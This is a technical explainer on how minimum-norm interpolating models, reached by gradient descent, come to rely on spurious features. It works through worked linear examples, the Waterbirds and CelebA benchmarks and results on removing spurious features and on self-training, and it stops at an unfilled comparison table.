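# Why Minimum-Norm Interpolating Models Rely on Spurious Features

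## Interpolation, minimum norm and spurious features

An interpolating model fits every training example exactly. Many models can do this because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than an exact fit requires. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new data, and the training method determines which setting the model ends up with. For linear models, the common methods lead to the setting with the smallest weights. That setting often predicts well on new data of the same kind, but it can also put weight on spurious features. A spurious feature correlates with the correct answer in the training data but may not do so when the model is used. A standard example is a classifier that identifies birds in photographs by the water behind them.

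Neural networks can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, although statisticians long took an exact fit as a warning sign because it reproduces the noise in the data. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) surveys the theory developed in response, mostly from 2018 to 2022 and mostly about linear models, where exact calculation is possible. The survey does not count the pretraining of large language models as a standard case, because pretraining often passes over the data only once or a few times and need not bring the error near zero. The theory therefore applies better to an image classifier trained until it makes no mistakes on its training data than to a chatbot.

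### Many exact fits and the smallest one

The input x to a linear model is a list of d numbers, called features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w·x = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd. The squared norm of the weights, ‖w‖² = w1² + … + wd², measures how large they are.

The weights must make the model's output equal the label y for each training example, so n examples give n equations in d unknown weights. If d is larger than n and no training input is a linear combination of the others, the equations have infinitely many solutions.

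One example and two features are enough to see this. Let the input be (1, 2) and the label 5, so that the only condition is

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5) all satisfy w1 + 2·w2 = 5, with squared norms of 25, 10 and 6.25. Substituting w1 = 5 − 2·w2 gives a squared norm of 25 − 20·w2 + 5·w2², which is lowest at w2 = 2. The minimum-norm solution is therefore (1, 2), with a squared norm of 5. All these weights give the same prediction on the training example, but for a new input (1, 0), the weights (5, 0) predict 5 and the weights (1, 2) predict 1.

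The minimum-norm solution uses both features, although either one alone would fit the data. Suppose the label is five times the first feature and does not depend on the second. The fit then gives the first feature a fifth of its correct weight and makes up the difference with the irrelevant second feature. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "bleeding" of signal into other features and identifies it as one of two root causes of poor prediction by interpolating models. The other is that methods that concentrate the weight on a few features fit the noise.

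### Why gradient descent ends there

Nothing in the training objective needs to mention the size of the weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a model, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For the loss ½(w·x − y)², each step is

w ← w + η(y − w·x)·x,

where η is the step size. The bracket is a single number, the remaining error. So every update is a multiple of the training input x.

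In the example, the weights start at (0, 0) and η = 0.1. The error is 5, so the first step adds 0.5 times (1, 2), which gives (0.5, 1). The error is now 2.5, so the second step adds 0.25 times (1, 2), which gives (0.75, 1.5). The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2). They can't reach (5, 0) because they always stay on the line of multiples of (1, 2).

With n examples the argument has three steps:

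1. Every update is a weighted sum of training inputs. Starting from zero, the weights therefore always have the form w = a1·x⁽¹⁾ + … + an·x⁽ⁿ⁾, or w = Xᵀa, where the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs.
2. Suppose training converges to an exact fit w. Any other exact fit is w + v, where v changes no training output, so v is perpendicular to every training input. Since w is a sum of training inputs, v is perpendicular to w as well.
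3. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². Every other exact fit is larger than w.

Putting w = Xᵀa into the condition Xw = y gives the solution in closed form:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = X⁺y,

where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the generalisation of a matrix inverse to matrices that are not square. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error, tends to the same solution as λ goes to zero, hence the name ridgeless regression.

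Starting at zero matters because gradient descent on this loss ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, a general rule given in Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*. From (2, −1), the example above ends at (3, 1), which has twice the squared norm of the smallest fit. Writing each weight as the square of another number and training that number also changes the outcome, towards a norm other than the Euclidean one. Such effects are called implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

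A small norm is not in itself evidence that a model's weights are on the right features. Writers often call small weights "simple" and infer that they should predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem of that kind links the low norm of a single model to good prediction. What researchers can prove about the minimum-norm solution depends on assumptions about the data. In a simulation by Dar and colleagues, with 32 examples and up to 128 features, the benefit of a larger model depended on where the true weights lay. Test error kept falling as the model grew past 32 features when the true weights were concentrated on the first 20, but when most of the true weight lay outside the features with the largest variance, the best model was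 too small to interpolate.

### Classification and the max-margin classifier

In classification, the label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of its output, w·x. The margin of an example is y·(w·x), which is positive when the model gets the example right. The usual training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If the data are separable, some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

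Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where it settles. The direction tends to that of the max-margin classifier, which is the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y·(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The margin in "max-margin" is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. This distance is 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights give the largest margin.

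The proof uses the fact that, under this loss, an example's contribution to the update is proportional to e^(−margin) when margins are large. An example with margin 15 has less than one hundredth of the influence of an example with margin 10, and the disparity widens as the weights grow. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, contribute noticeably, and the direction of the weights becomes a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This condition identifies the solution of the minimisation problem above.

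Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the limit, but convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the distance to the max-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t. A classifier can therefore label all its training data correctly, with a tiny loss, and still be some way from the max-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size of each weight, has a different bias.

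### When the two solutions coincide

The max-margin classifier must give every example a margin of at least 1, whereas minimum-norm regression on the labels +1 and −1 gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Suppose two examples with label +1 are at (1, 0) and (3, 1). The max-margin classifier has weights (1, 0), which give margins of 1 and 3 and a squared norm of 1. Minimum-norm regression has to reduce the second margin to 1, so its weights are (1, −2), with a squared norm of 5.

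Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that, with enough features, every training example becomes a support vector with margin exactly 1, so the max-margin classifier and the minimum-norm fit to the labels have the same weights. For n examples with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, they showed that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n when d > 10·n·ln n + n − 1. For 32 examples, 1,141 features are enough.

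Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, give a condition that explains why. All examples are support vectors exactly when, for each of them, the minimum-norm fit to the *other* examples gives it a margin below 1. In the case above this fails, because a fit to (1, 0) alone already gives (3, 1) a margin of 3. With a great many independent features, any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the other examples provide almost no information about the one left out, and the condition holds. For equal-variance Gaussian features, they located the changeover at d = 2·n·ln n. They also proved that the support vector machine and the minimum-norm fit are extremely unlikely to coincide in large samples if d grows only in proportion to n.

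With 5,000 training examples, this would require about 85,000 independent features. Unequal feature variances make the requirement harder to meet. The general condition of Muthukumar and colleagues requires the total variance of all features to exceed the largest single variance by a factor of at least 72·n·√n·ln n, so no single feature may dominate. A strong spurious feature can break the condition because it lets the other examples predict the one left out. The coincidence is useful when it holds, because the formula X⁺y then also describes the max-margin classifier, which has no such formula in general. Otherwise the two solutions need separate treatment, though both are the smallest weights that meet their constraints.

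### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds both in training and in use. A spurious feature correlates with the label in training, but that correlation may weaken or reverse in use. A spurious feature can still be informative. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which defines a spurious correlation as a statistical connection without a causal one, proves that relying on it can improve predictions as long as the test data resemble the training data. The harm appears when the test data differ from the training data, or when performance is measured on the cases where the correlation fails.

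Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, now a standard test, to study reliance on spurious features in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Their second image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the label is whether the hair is blond and the spurious feature is gender.

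Label and spurious feature together divide each dataset into four groups. The majority groups are those where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority groups are those where it does not. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

| Dataset | Group | Spurious feature agrees with label | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | yes | 3,498 | 73% |
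| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | yes | 1,057 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | no | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | no | 56 | 1% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | yes | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | yes | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | no | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Blond man | no | 1,387 | 1% |

The terms *majority* and *minority* suit Waterbirds better than CelebA, where non-blond women are called a "minority" group even though they are the largest of the four. Only 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so gender nearly determines hair color for men, but not for women. A model that relies on gender is therefore most likely to fail on blond men.

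An average hides what happens in small groups. A rule that looked only at the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, an error of 5%, and wrong for every image in the two minority groups. The usual measure is therefore the worst-group error, which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, define as the highest of the four groups' error rates:

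worst-group error = max over groups g of P(model is wrong | example is in g).

For the background rule it is 100%.

Trained networks fall between the extremes. In the 2019 experiments, a ResNet50, a standard image network, fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly. Its average test error was 2.7%, with the groups weighted as in training, and its worst-group error was 40%. On CelebA the figures were 5.2% and 58.9%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in Waterbirds, where three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". This may slightly inflate the measured error, but the gap between average and worst-group error is even wider on CelebA, which doesn't have this fault.

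Training error doesn't reveal any of this, since an interpolating model makes no training errors in any group. Two different models can both fit Waterbirds perfectly. One could use the bird and memorise the few birds that are hard to recognise. The other could use the background and memorise the 240 photographs where the background misleads. Memorising here means fitting a training example through its own noise, which does not help on new examples. Gradient descent from zero leads a linear model to the solution with the smaller squared norm, but the norm contains no information about which correlations will last. This leaves open why the solution with smaller weights is so often the one that uses the background.

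## How a redundant feature lowers the norm in noiseless regression

A minimum-norm model can use a spurious feature even when that feature adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for noiseless linear regression where the core features exactly determine both the label and the spurious feature. A model could predict every label correctly from the core features alone, but the minimum-norm solution almost always gives the spurious feature some weight, because spreading a prediction over more inputs allows smaller weights.

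The obvious remedy for a spurious feature is to delete it, for example by masking words like "gay" or "Muslim" before a model rates how toxic a comment is, but this often lowers accuracy. Researchers had attributed the drop to core features being too noisy or incomplete to work alone, or to the deletion damaging them. Neither explanation can apply in this setting, because the core features determine the label exactly and the spurious feature is a separate input. Any change in accuracy therefore comes from which exact fit the training method picks.

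### The weight on the redundant feature

Let z be the list of d core features. The label is y = θ*·z and the spurious feature is s = β*·z, where θ* and β* are fixed lists of d numbers. The number of training examples, n, is less than d. The *core model* is the minimum-norm fit that uses only z. The *full model* is the minimum-norm fit that uses z and s, with weights w on z and weight c on s.

The training data determine the true weights θ* only along the directions that the training inputs span. If the rows of Z are the training inputs, the matrix Π = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z projects any vector onto these seen directions, and I − Π projects it onto the unseen ones. The closed form for the minimum-norm solution shows that the core model has weights Πθ*, which match θ* in the seen directions and are zero in the unseen ones.

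To find the full model, hold c fixed for a moment. The core features then have to supply the rest of the label, y − c·s, which equals (θ* − cβ*)·z. The smallest weights that do so are w = Πθ* − cΠβ*, and the total squared norm is

‖Πθ* − cΠβ*‖² + c² = ‖Πθ*‖² − 2c·θ*ᵀΠβ* + c²·(1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

This is a parabola in c with its lowest point at

c = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

Setting c = 0 would give the core model back, with squared norm ‖Πθ*‖². The best c lowers that by

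(θ*ᵀΠβ*)² / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

The quantity θ*ᵀΠβ* measures how much θ* and β* agree in the seen directions. Unless it is zero, using s lowers the norm of the weights, so the full model uses s. The 1 in the denominator is there because the weight on s also counts toward the norm. It keeps the model from relying on s entirely, so c would stay below 1 even if s were identical to the label.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with one training example and two core features. Let θ* = (2, 2) and β* = (1, α) for any number α, and let the training input be z = (1, 0). Then y = 2 and s = 1. The core model has weights (2, 0) and a squared norm of 4. The full model has weights (1, 0) on the core features and c = 1 on s, so its squared norm is 1 + 1 = 2. The formulas give the same results. Since θ*ᵀΠβ* = 2 and β*ᵀΠβ* = 1, c = 2/2 = 1 and the squared norm drops by 4/2 = 2.

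### What the full model assumes about unseen directions

The second core feature never varies in this training set, so the data contain no information about its weight. The core model sets it to 0. The full model also appears to set it to 0, but s depends on the second feature. Replacing s by z1 + α·z2 turns the full model's prediction, z1 + s, into

2·z1 + α·z2.

The full model therefore gives the unseen feature a weight of α, whereas the true weight is 2. If α is 2, the full model is right everywhere, and deleting s would make it worse. If α is −2, the full model's error on the unseen feature is twice the core model's. Including s reduces the error when α is between 0 and 4.

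The same substitution works for any training set. Once s is written in terms of z, the full model has effective weights

Πθ* + c·(I − Π)β*.

Both models match θ* in the seen directions, as any exact fit to noiseless data must. In the unseen directions, the core model estimates θ* as zero and the full model estimates it as c times β*. The training data supports neither estimate. The full model in effect extrapolates from how the label and s moved together in training, and its accuracy depends on how closely β* resembles θ* in the unseen directions too.

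Suppose there is enough training data for the examples to span all d directions, so that Π is the identity matrix. Both models then predict perfectly as long as s = β*·z, and the full model's accuracy no longer depends on a lucky guess about directions missing from the data. But the full model still gives s the weight c = θ*ᵀβ* / (1 + ‖β*‖²), so its output changes if s changes while z stays the same.

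Khani and Liang define robust error as the error when an adversary may replace s with the worst value in its possible range. They prove that the full model's robust error is never below the core model's. The core model doesn't use s, so its robust error equals its ordinary error. For any input, setting s = (Πβ*)·z makes the two models give the same prediction. The adversary can choose that value, so the full model's robust error is at least as high as the core model's.

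### When removal raises the error

For ordinary error the answer depends on the test data. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the core features over the test data, so that Σ22 is the average of z2² and Σ23 the average of z2·z3. One can compute Σ for the whole test set or for a single group. Write u = (I − Π)θ* and v = (I − Π)β* for the unseen parts of the two vectors. The mean squared errors are

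core model: uᵀΣu

full model: (u − cv)ᵀΣ(u − cv).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves c²·vᵀΣv − 2c·uᵀΣv. This gives Khani and Liang's Proposition 1. Removing s raises the error exactly when c and uᵀΣv have the same sign and

|c| < 2·|uᵀΣv| / vᵀΣv.

The ratio uᵀΣv / vᵀΣv is the weight on s that gives this group the lowest error. The condition holds when c is closer to that weight than zero is. But c depends only on the seen directions, while the best weight depends only on the unseen directions and how much the group varies along them.

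An example with three core features shows how this affects groups. Let θ* = (2, 2, 2) and β* = (1, 2, −2), and let z = (1, 0, 0) be the only training input. Again y = 2, s = 1 and c = 1.

| | Weight on z1 | Weight on z2 | Weight on z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Core model | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Full model, with s written in terms of z | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The full model happens to be right about the second feature and is off by 4 on the third, so its error is 16Σ33. The core model is off by 2 on both, so its error is 4Σ22 + 8Σ23 + 4Σ33. Removing s therefore lowers the error when

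Σ22 + 2Σ23 < 3Σ33.

For a group that varies only in the second feature, removal turns an error of zero into 4Σ22. For a group that varies only in the third, it cuts the error from 16Σ33 to 4Σ33. If both features have variance 1 and no correlation, the error falls from 16 to 8. (The paper's text swaps the two groups and prints the condition as 3Σ22 + 2Σ23 ≤ Σ33, which would wrongly say that removal does not help in this last case. The weights it reports give the version above.)

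Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, that adding correct, noiseless training data can make a minimum-norm model worse. Removing s is a special case, because it is equivalent to adding one training example with z = 0, s = 1 and y = 0, which forces c to zero. The label of this example is correct, since s has no effect on y.

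In the paper's illustration, the original training input is (0, 0, 1) and the extra one is (1, 1, 0). Suppose the true weights on the first two features are 1 and 0. Without the extra example, the model gives both features a weight of 0, which is wrong only for the first. With it, the two weights must add up to 1, and the minimum-norm solution sets each to ½. This reduces the error from the first feature but introduces error from the second, and the total error rises if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first.

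Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data cannot cause this harm when all inputs have equal variance and are uncorrelated, because the norm that training minimises then weights mistakes in the same way as the test error. This guarantee does not apply to a redundant feature s, because s is a function of z and the inputs (z, s) are therefore correlated.

### Why disjoint features and balanced data are not enough

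A minimum-norm model can use s even when the label and s depend on different core features. Suppose there are four core features, the label is z1 + z2, and s is z3 + z4. The one training input is (1, 0, 1, 0), so y = 1 and s = 1. The first feature, the third feature and s all equal 1, so the minimum-norm fit gives each a weight of 1/3.

On the test input (0, 1, 0, 1), where again y = 1 and s = 1, the core model predicts 0 because the second and fourth features did not vary in training. The full model predicts 1/3, which is closer to y. On the test input (0, 1, 0, −1), where y = 1 and s = −1, the full model predicts −1/3, so the core model's 0 is closer. Removing s increases the error in the first case and reduces it in the second, although the label does not depend on s in either.

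Khani and Liang prove that with four or more core features and fewer than d − 1 examples, for any θ* and β* that are not proportional, there are a training set and two test sets for which removing s raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. If θ* and β* are proportional, the full model is never worse than the model without s.

If the features are disjoint and the core features also have equal variance and no correlation at test time, removing s lowers the error whenever c is not zero. Disjointness makes θ*ᵀβ* zero, so any agreement between θ* and β* in the seen directions is offset by equal disagreement in the unseen ones, and the full model extrapolates the wrong way. With disjoint features, the model also relies on s only because the sample is small, since c becomes zero once the training data span every direction.

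Another popular remedy is to balance the dataset so that the spurious feature and the label are statistically independent, for instance by collecting equally many toxic and harmless comments for each identity term. Independence doesn't make c zero. Written in terms of the training labels Y and the spurious values S, the weight is

c = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S),

and the matrix in the middle depends on the core features. Take four perpendicular training inputs, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1. This set is perfectly balanced. If the two inputs where s agrees with the label have length 1 and the other two have length 2, then c = 1.5/3.5, or 3/7. The shorter inputs need larger weights to fit, so it pays to let s do part of their work even though s makes the longer inputs harder to fit.

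How often s and y occur together doesn't determine whether to remove s either, even if those frequencies stay the same in use. In an example from the paper, the training set has two inputs with s = 1, one with label 1 and one with label 0. The test set has the same pairs of s and y, but its inputs vary in two core features that training never showed. The core model predicts 0 for both test inputs and the full model predicts −1/3 for both, so the full model is worse on each. Khani and Liang prove that for any S and Y that are not proportional, some choice of core features makes removing s help and another makes it hurt.

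I read these results as showing what is possible. They rely on constructed core features and do not measure how often balancing fails on real-world data.

### Removing one of two spurious features

With several spurious features, the weight on each depends on the others. If s1 and s2 have coefficients β1 and β2, the weight on s1 is

c1 = (θ*ᵀΠβ1 − c2·β1ᵀΠβ2) / (1 + β1ᵀΠβ1).

When the two features agree in the seen directions and s2 has a positive weight, the subtracted term lowers c1, so removing s2 raises c1.

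In the paper's example, θ* = (2, 2, 2), β1 = (1, −3, 0) and β2 = (1, 0, −3), and the one training input is again (1, 0, 0). The inputs z1, s1 and s2 all equal 1 and the label is 2, so each gets a weight of 2/3. Removing s2 raises the weights on z1 and s1 to 1 each, which changes the effective weights on the three core features from (2, −2, −2) to (2, −3, 0). The error on the third feature falls from 4 to 2, but the error on the second rises from 4 to 5. Removing both spurious features would leave an error of 2 on each.

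The weight on the core feature z1 also rises from 2/3 to 1, so the weight on s1 has not grown relative to it. In classification, only relative weights affect the predicted label, and the harm takes a slightly different form. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives this harm for a max-margin classifier whose core and spurious features all match the label in training. Each feature contributes the square of its size to the output, positive where it agrees with the label and negative where it does not.

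Suppose the core feature contributes 2 and two spurious features contribute 2 and 3. On examples where only the larger spurious feature misleads, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier is right. Removing the smaller spurious feature, which had helped offset the larger one, lowers the total to −1, and the classifier gets these examples wrong. On the worst group, where both spurious features mislead, the same removal raises the total from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

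Larger networks behave similarly. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of urban and country cars in which the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. A standard ResNet-50 lost 14.6 points of accuracy when only the background didn't match the car and 11.3 points when only the object didn't. Training it to do well on the worst groups, defined by background alone, cut the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 26.9.

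Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature and neutralised each feature by editing it at random in the training images. Editing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and editing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background edited, 85.8% with the watermark edited, and 98.2% with both. The side effect therefore does occur in networks, but in this experiment it was small compared with the gain in worst-group accuracy.

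### Keeping the predictions without the feature

The full model's effective weights, Πθ* + c·(I − Π)β*, apply only to core features, so a model that never receives s could make the same predictions if it learned those weights. It could learn them with unlabelled data, but not from the labelled data alone, which contain no information about β* in the unseen directions.

Khani and Liang use robust self-training, which has three steps here:

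1. Train the full model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for a larger set of unlabelled examples, for which both z and s are known.
3. Train a new model on z alone, fitting the true labels and the predicted ones together.

If there are more than d unlabelled examples and they span every direction, only the weights above fit them all. The new model makes the same predictions as the full model on any input where s = β*·z, and changing s does not affect its predictions.

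Self-training also copies the full model's mistakes. In the three-feature case, the new model would have weights (2, 2, −2) and would still be off by 4 on the third feature. Self-training therefore protects against a changed s, but in the linear theory it doesn't help a group on which the full model extrapolates badly.

For adversarial training, where the extra data are slightly altered copies of the training inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a stronger result. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, self-training gives a model that is fully robust to the alterations and has no more ordinary error than the model it started from. In their experiments with neural networks, self-training recovered only part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% with ordinary training,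 87.3% with adversarial training, and 91.8% with adversarial training plus self-training on 500,000 unlabelled images.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) finds that self-training can make a model stop using a spurious feature when the unlabelled data come from a setting where the correlation is absent, if the classes are well separated and the starting classifier is reasonably accurate. *In-N-Out* (2020) finds that giving a model extra information as an input can hurt its performance on real data from a new setting, but pretraining a model to predict that information helps.

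### Experiments on small networks and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested three classification tasks and averaged each result over 50 runs. In every task, only the full model receives the extra input s.

In Double-MNIST, each example consists of two handwritten digits side by side. The task is to name the left digit, and s is the label of the right digit, which matches the left in 90% of examples. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and s records whether they are wearing earrings. Most people with earrings wear lipstick, and most people without earrings do not. According to an explainer by the Stanford AI Lab, the network received the flattened photograph together with the earrings variable, which was scaled by a multiplier that the researchers tuned. Scaling a feature up lets the network use it with a smaller weight. Both image tasks used a network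 with one hidden layer of 128 units, 1,000 labelled examples and 50,000 unlabelled ones.

The third task was to detect toxic Wikipedia comments, with 17 identity terms as the spurious features. In the core model's input, a neutral token replaced these terms. The classifier was logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 500 labelled comments.

| Dataset and group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Full model, worst value of s | Self-trained model without s |
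|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 47.3% | 92.7% |
| Same digit | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 49.6% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 56.7% |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
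| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% | 85.2% |
| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 74.9% | 89.6% |

Removing s lowered average accuracy by about a point on all three tasks. The effects on groups were much larger and went in both directions. In CelebA, accuracy fell 10.9 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and rose 25.8 points for people with earrings but no lipstick. On both image tasks, the group with the lowest accuracy gained the most, so someone trying to reduce worst-group error would remove s even though average accuracy falls.

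In toxic-comment detection, the largest changes were on comments containing the word "gay". Accuracy fell by 40 points on the toxic ones and rose by 19 on the harmless ones, as one would expect if the full model had treated the word as a sign of toxicity. Removal also narrowed the widest accuracy gap between identity terms, from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 on harmless ones.

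The researchers also tested the prediction about two spurious features by giving the CelebA network hair color as well as earrings. Removing hair color lowered accuracy on the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%. The loss from setting earrings to the worst value grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Both changes are modest but in the predicted direction.

These results fit the theory but test its mechanism only loosely. The experiments measure accuracy, not the size of the weights, so they can't show that the networks used s because it gave a smaller norm. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that a small network trained on 1,000 labelled photographs detects lipstick imperfectly, so the earring feature gives it useful information that it could not extract from the pixels. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the core features determine the label exactly.

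Double-MNIST comes closest to that assumption, since a network trained on 50,000 examples reached 98.3% accuracy from the same kind of input. The gap between the full and core models also shrank as the training set grew, which is expected if fewer directions remain unseen. But a network that recognizes digits more accurately also gains less from a hint, so this trend doesn't separate the two explanations.

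In Double-MNIST, deleting s, the label of the right-hand digit, removed the most convenient copy of the spurious information but left the digit itself in the image. The core model was still about 31 points less accurate when the two digits differed.

Self-training is the sharpest test of the theory, which predicts that the new model will match the full model in every group. The new model roughly did so on Double-MNIST, but on CelebA it did better than predicted in the earrings-only group, with an accuracy of 58.7%, against 33.3% for the full model and 59.1% for the core model. This is likely because the network could not recover the earrings variable from the photograph well enough to copy the full model's use of it. Self-training helped little on toxic comments. Khani and Liang attribute this partly to the data, in which some comments are toxic only in combination with a particular identity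 term and some harmless remarks are labeled toxic.

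## How the minimum norm trades a core feature for memorised exceptions

The regression results above assumed core features that determine the label exactly, but in real data core features are usually noisy. A bird may be half hidden, or may look like a species from the other class. To interpolate, a model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise the training examples it would otherwise get wrong, while a model that relies on a spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2020 that each memorised example adds to the norm of the weights, so the minimum-norm solution tends to rely on whichever feature leaves less to memorise. The spurious feature leaves less to memorise when it is much cleaner than the core feature and the minority groups are small.

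### The cost of memorising one example

In their linear model, each input has three parts:

- a core feature z, which equals the label y (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise;
- a spurious feature s, which equals y in the majority groups and −y in the minority groups, plus Gaussian noise of its own;
- a list e of N noise features, which are independent of everything else and have variance L/N each.

Dividing by N keeps the squared length of e close to L, however many noise features there are. The dot product of two examples' noise lists is typically about L/√N. With a million noise features, that is a thousandth of L, so the two lists are almost perpendicular.

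The model's output is b·z + c·s + v·e, with one weight for the core feature, one for the spurious feature and N for the noise. As in any minimum-norm solution, v is a weighted sum of the training examples' noise lists, v = a1·e⁽¹⁾ + … + an·e⁽ⁿ⁾. Because the lists are nearly perpendicular, the term aᵢ·e⁽ⁱ⁾ changes the output on example i by aᵢ·L and has almost no effect on any other example, in training or in use, so the model can use it to memorise example i.

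Raising the margin of example i by m takes a coefficient of size m/L, which adds (m/L)²·L = m²/L to the squared norm. The costs of different examples simply add up, again because the lists are perpendicular. An example needs memorising only if z and s leave its margin below 1, so the smallest squared norm for given b and c is

‖w‖² = b² + c² + (1/L)·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(b·zᵢ + c·sᵢ))².

A weight on z or s adds the same amount to the squared norm however many examples it helps, whereas memorisation adds to it for every example. With thousands of examples, the memorisation terms dominate, so the best b and c are those that leave the smallest sum of squared shortfalls.

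### Two bounds on the norm

Consider first a model that ignores the core feature. If s has very little noise, a moderate weight on it gives every majority example a margin of at least 1. The same weight pushes every minority example to the wrong side, and the model has to memorise all of them. Sagawa and colleagues construct such a model with a weight of 1.3125 on s and a boost of 2.61 to each minority margin. Its squared norm is about

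1.7 + 6.8·(number of minority examples)/L.

Now consider a model that ignores the spurious feature. If the noise in z has variance 1, then z has the wrong sign on 16% of examples, in all groups alike. No weight on z can fix those. Each one needs a boost of at least 1, so the squared norm is at least about

0.16·n/L.

The first bound grows with the number of minority examples and the second with the size of the whole training set. When memorisation accounts for most of the norm, the bounds imply that the spurious-only model has the smaller norm if fewer than about 2% of the examples are in the minority. The bounds are loose, so the true threshold is a larger minority share.

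### A worked count

We can use the cost formula to find the crossover in an idealised case with 1,000 examples, perfectly perpendicular noise lists and L = 10. In this case, s is exactly +1 or −1, the noise in z has variance 1, and 50 examples are in the minority, the same 5% share as in Waterbirds.

With only the spurious feature, each majority example is short of the required margin by 1 − c and each minority example by 1 + c. The squared norm is

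c² + 95(1 − c)² + 5(1 + c)²,

which is lowest at c = 90/101, or about 0.89, where it equals 19.8. The 50 minority examples account for 17.9 of that.

With only the core feature, the shortfall varies from example to example. If g is a standard normal random number, the expected squared norm is

b² + 100·E[max(0, 1 − b(1 + g))²].

This is lowest at b ≈ 0.66, where it equals 46.7. About 70% of the examples then need at least some memorising.

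The minimum-norm solution is free to use both features, and it does:

| Model | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Squared norm | Error on new minority examples | Error on new majority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
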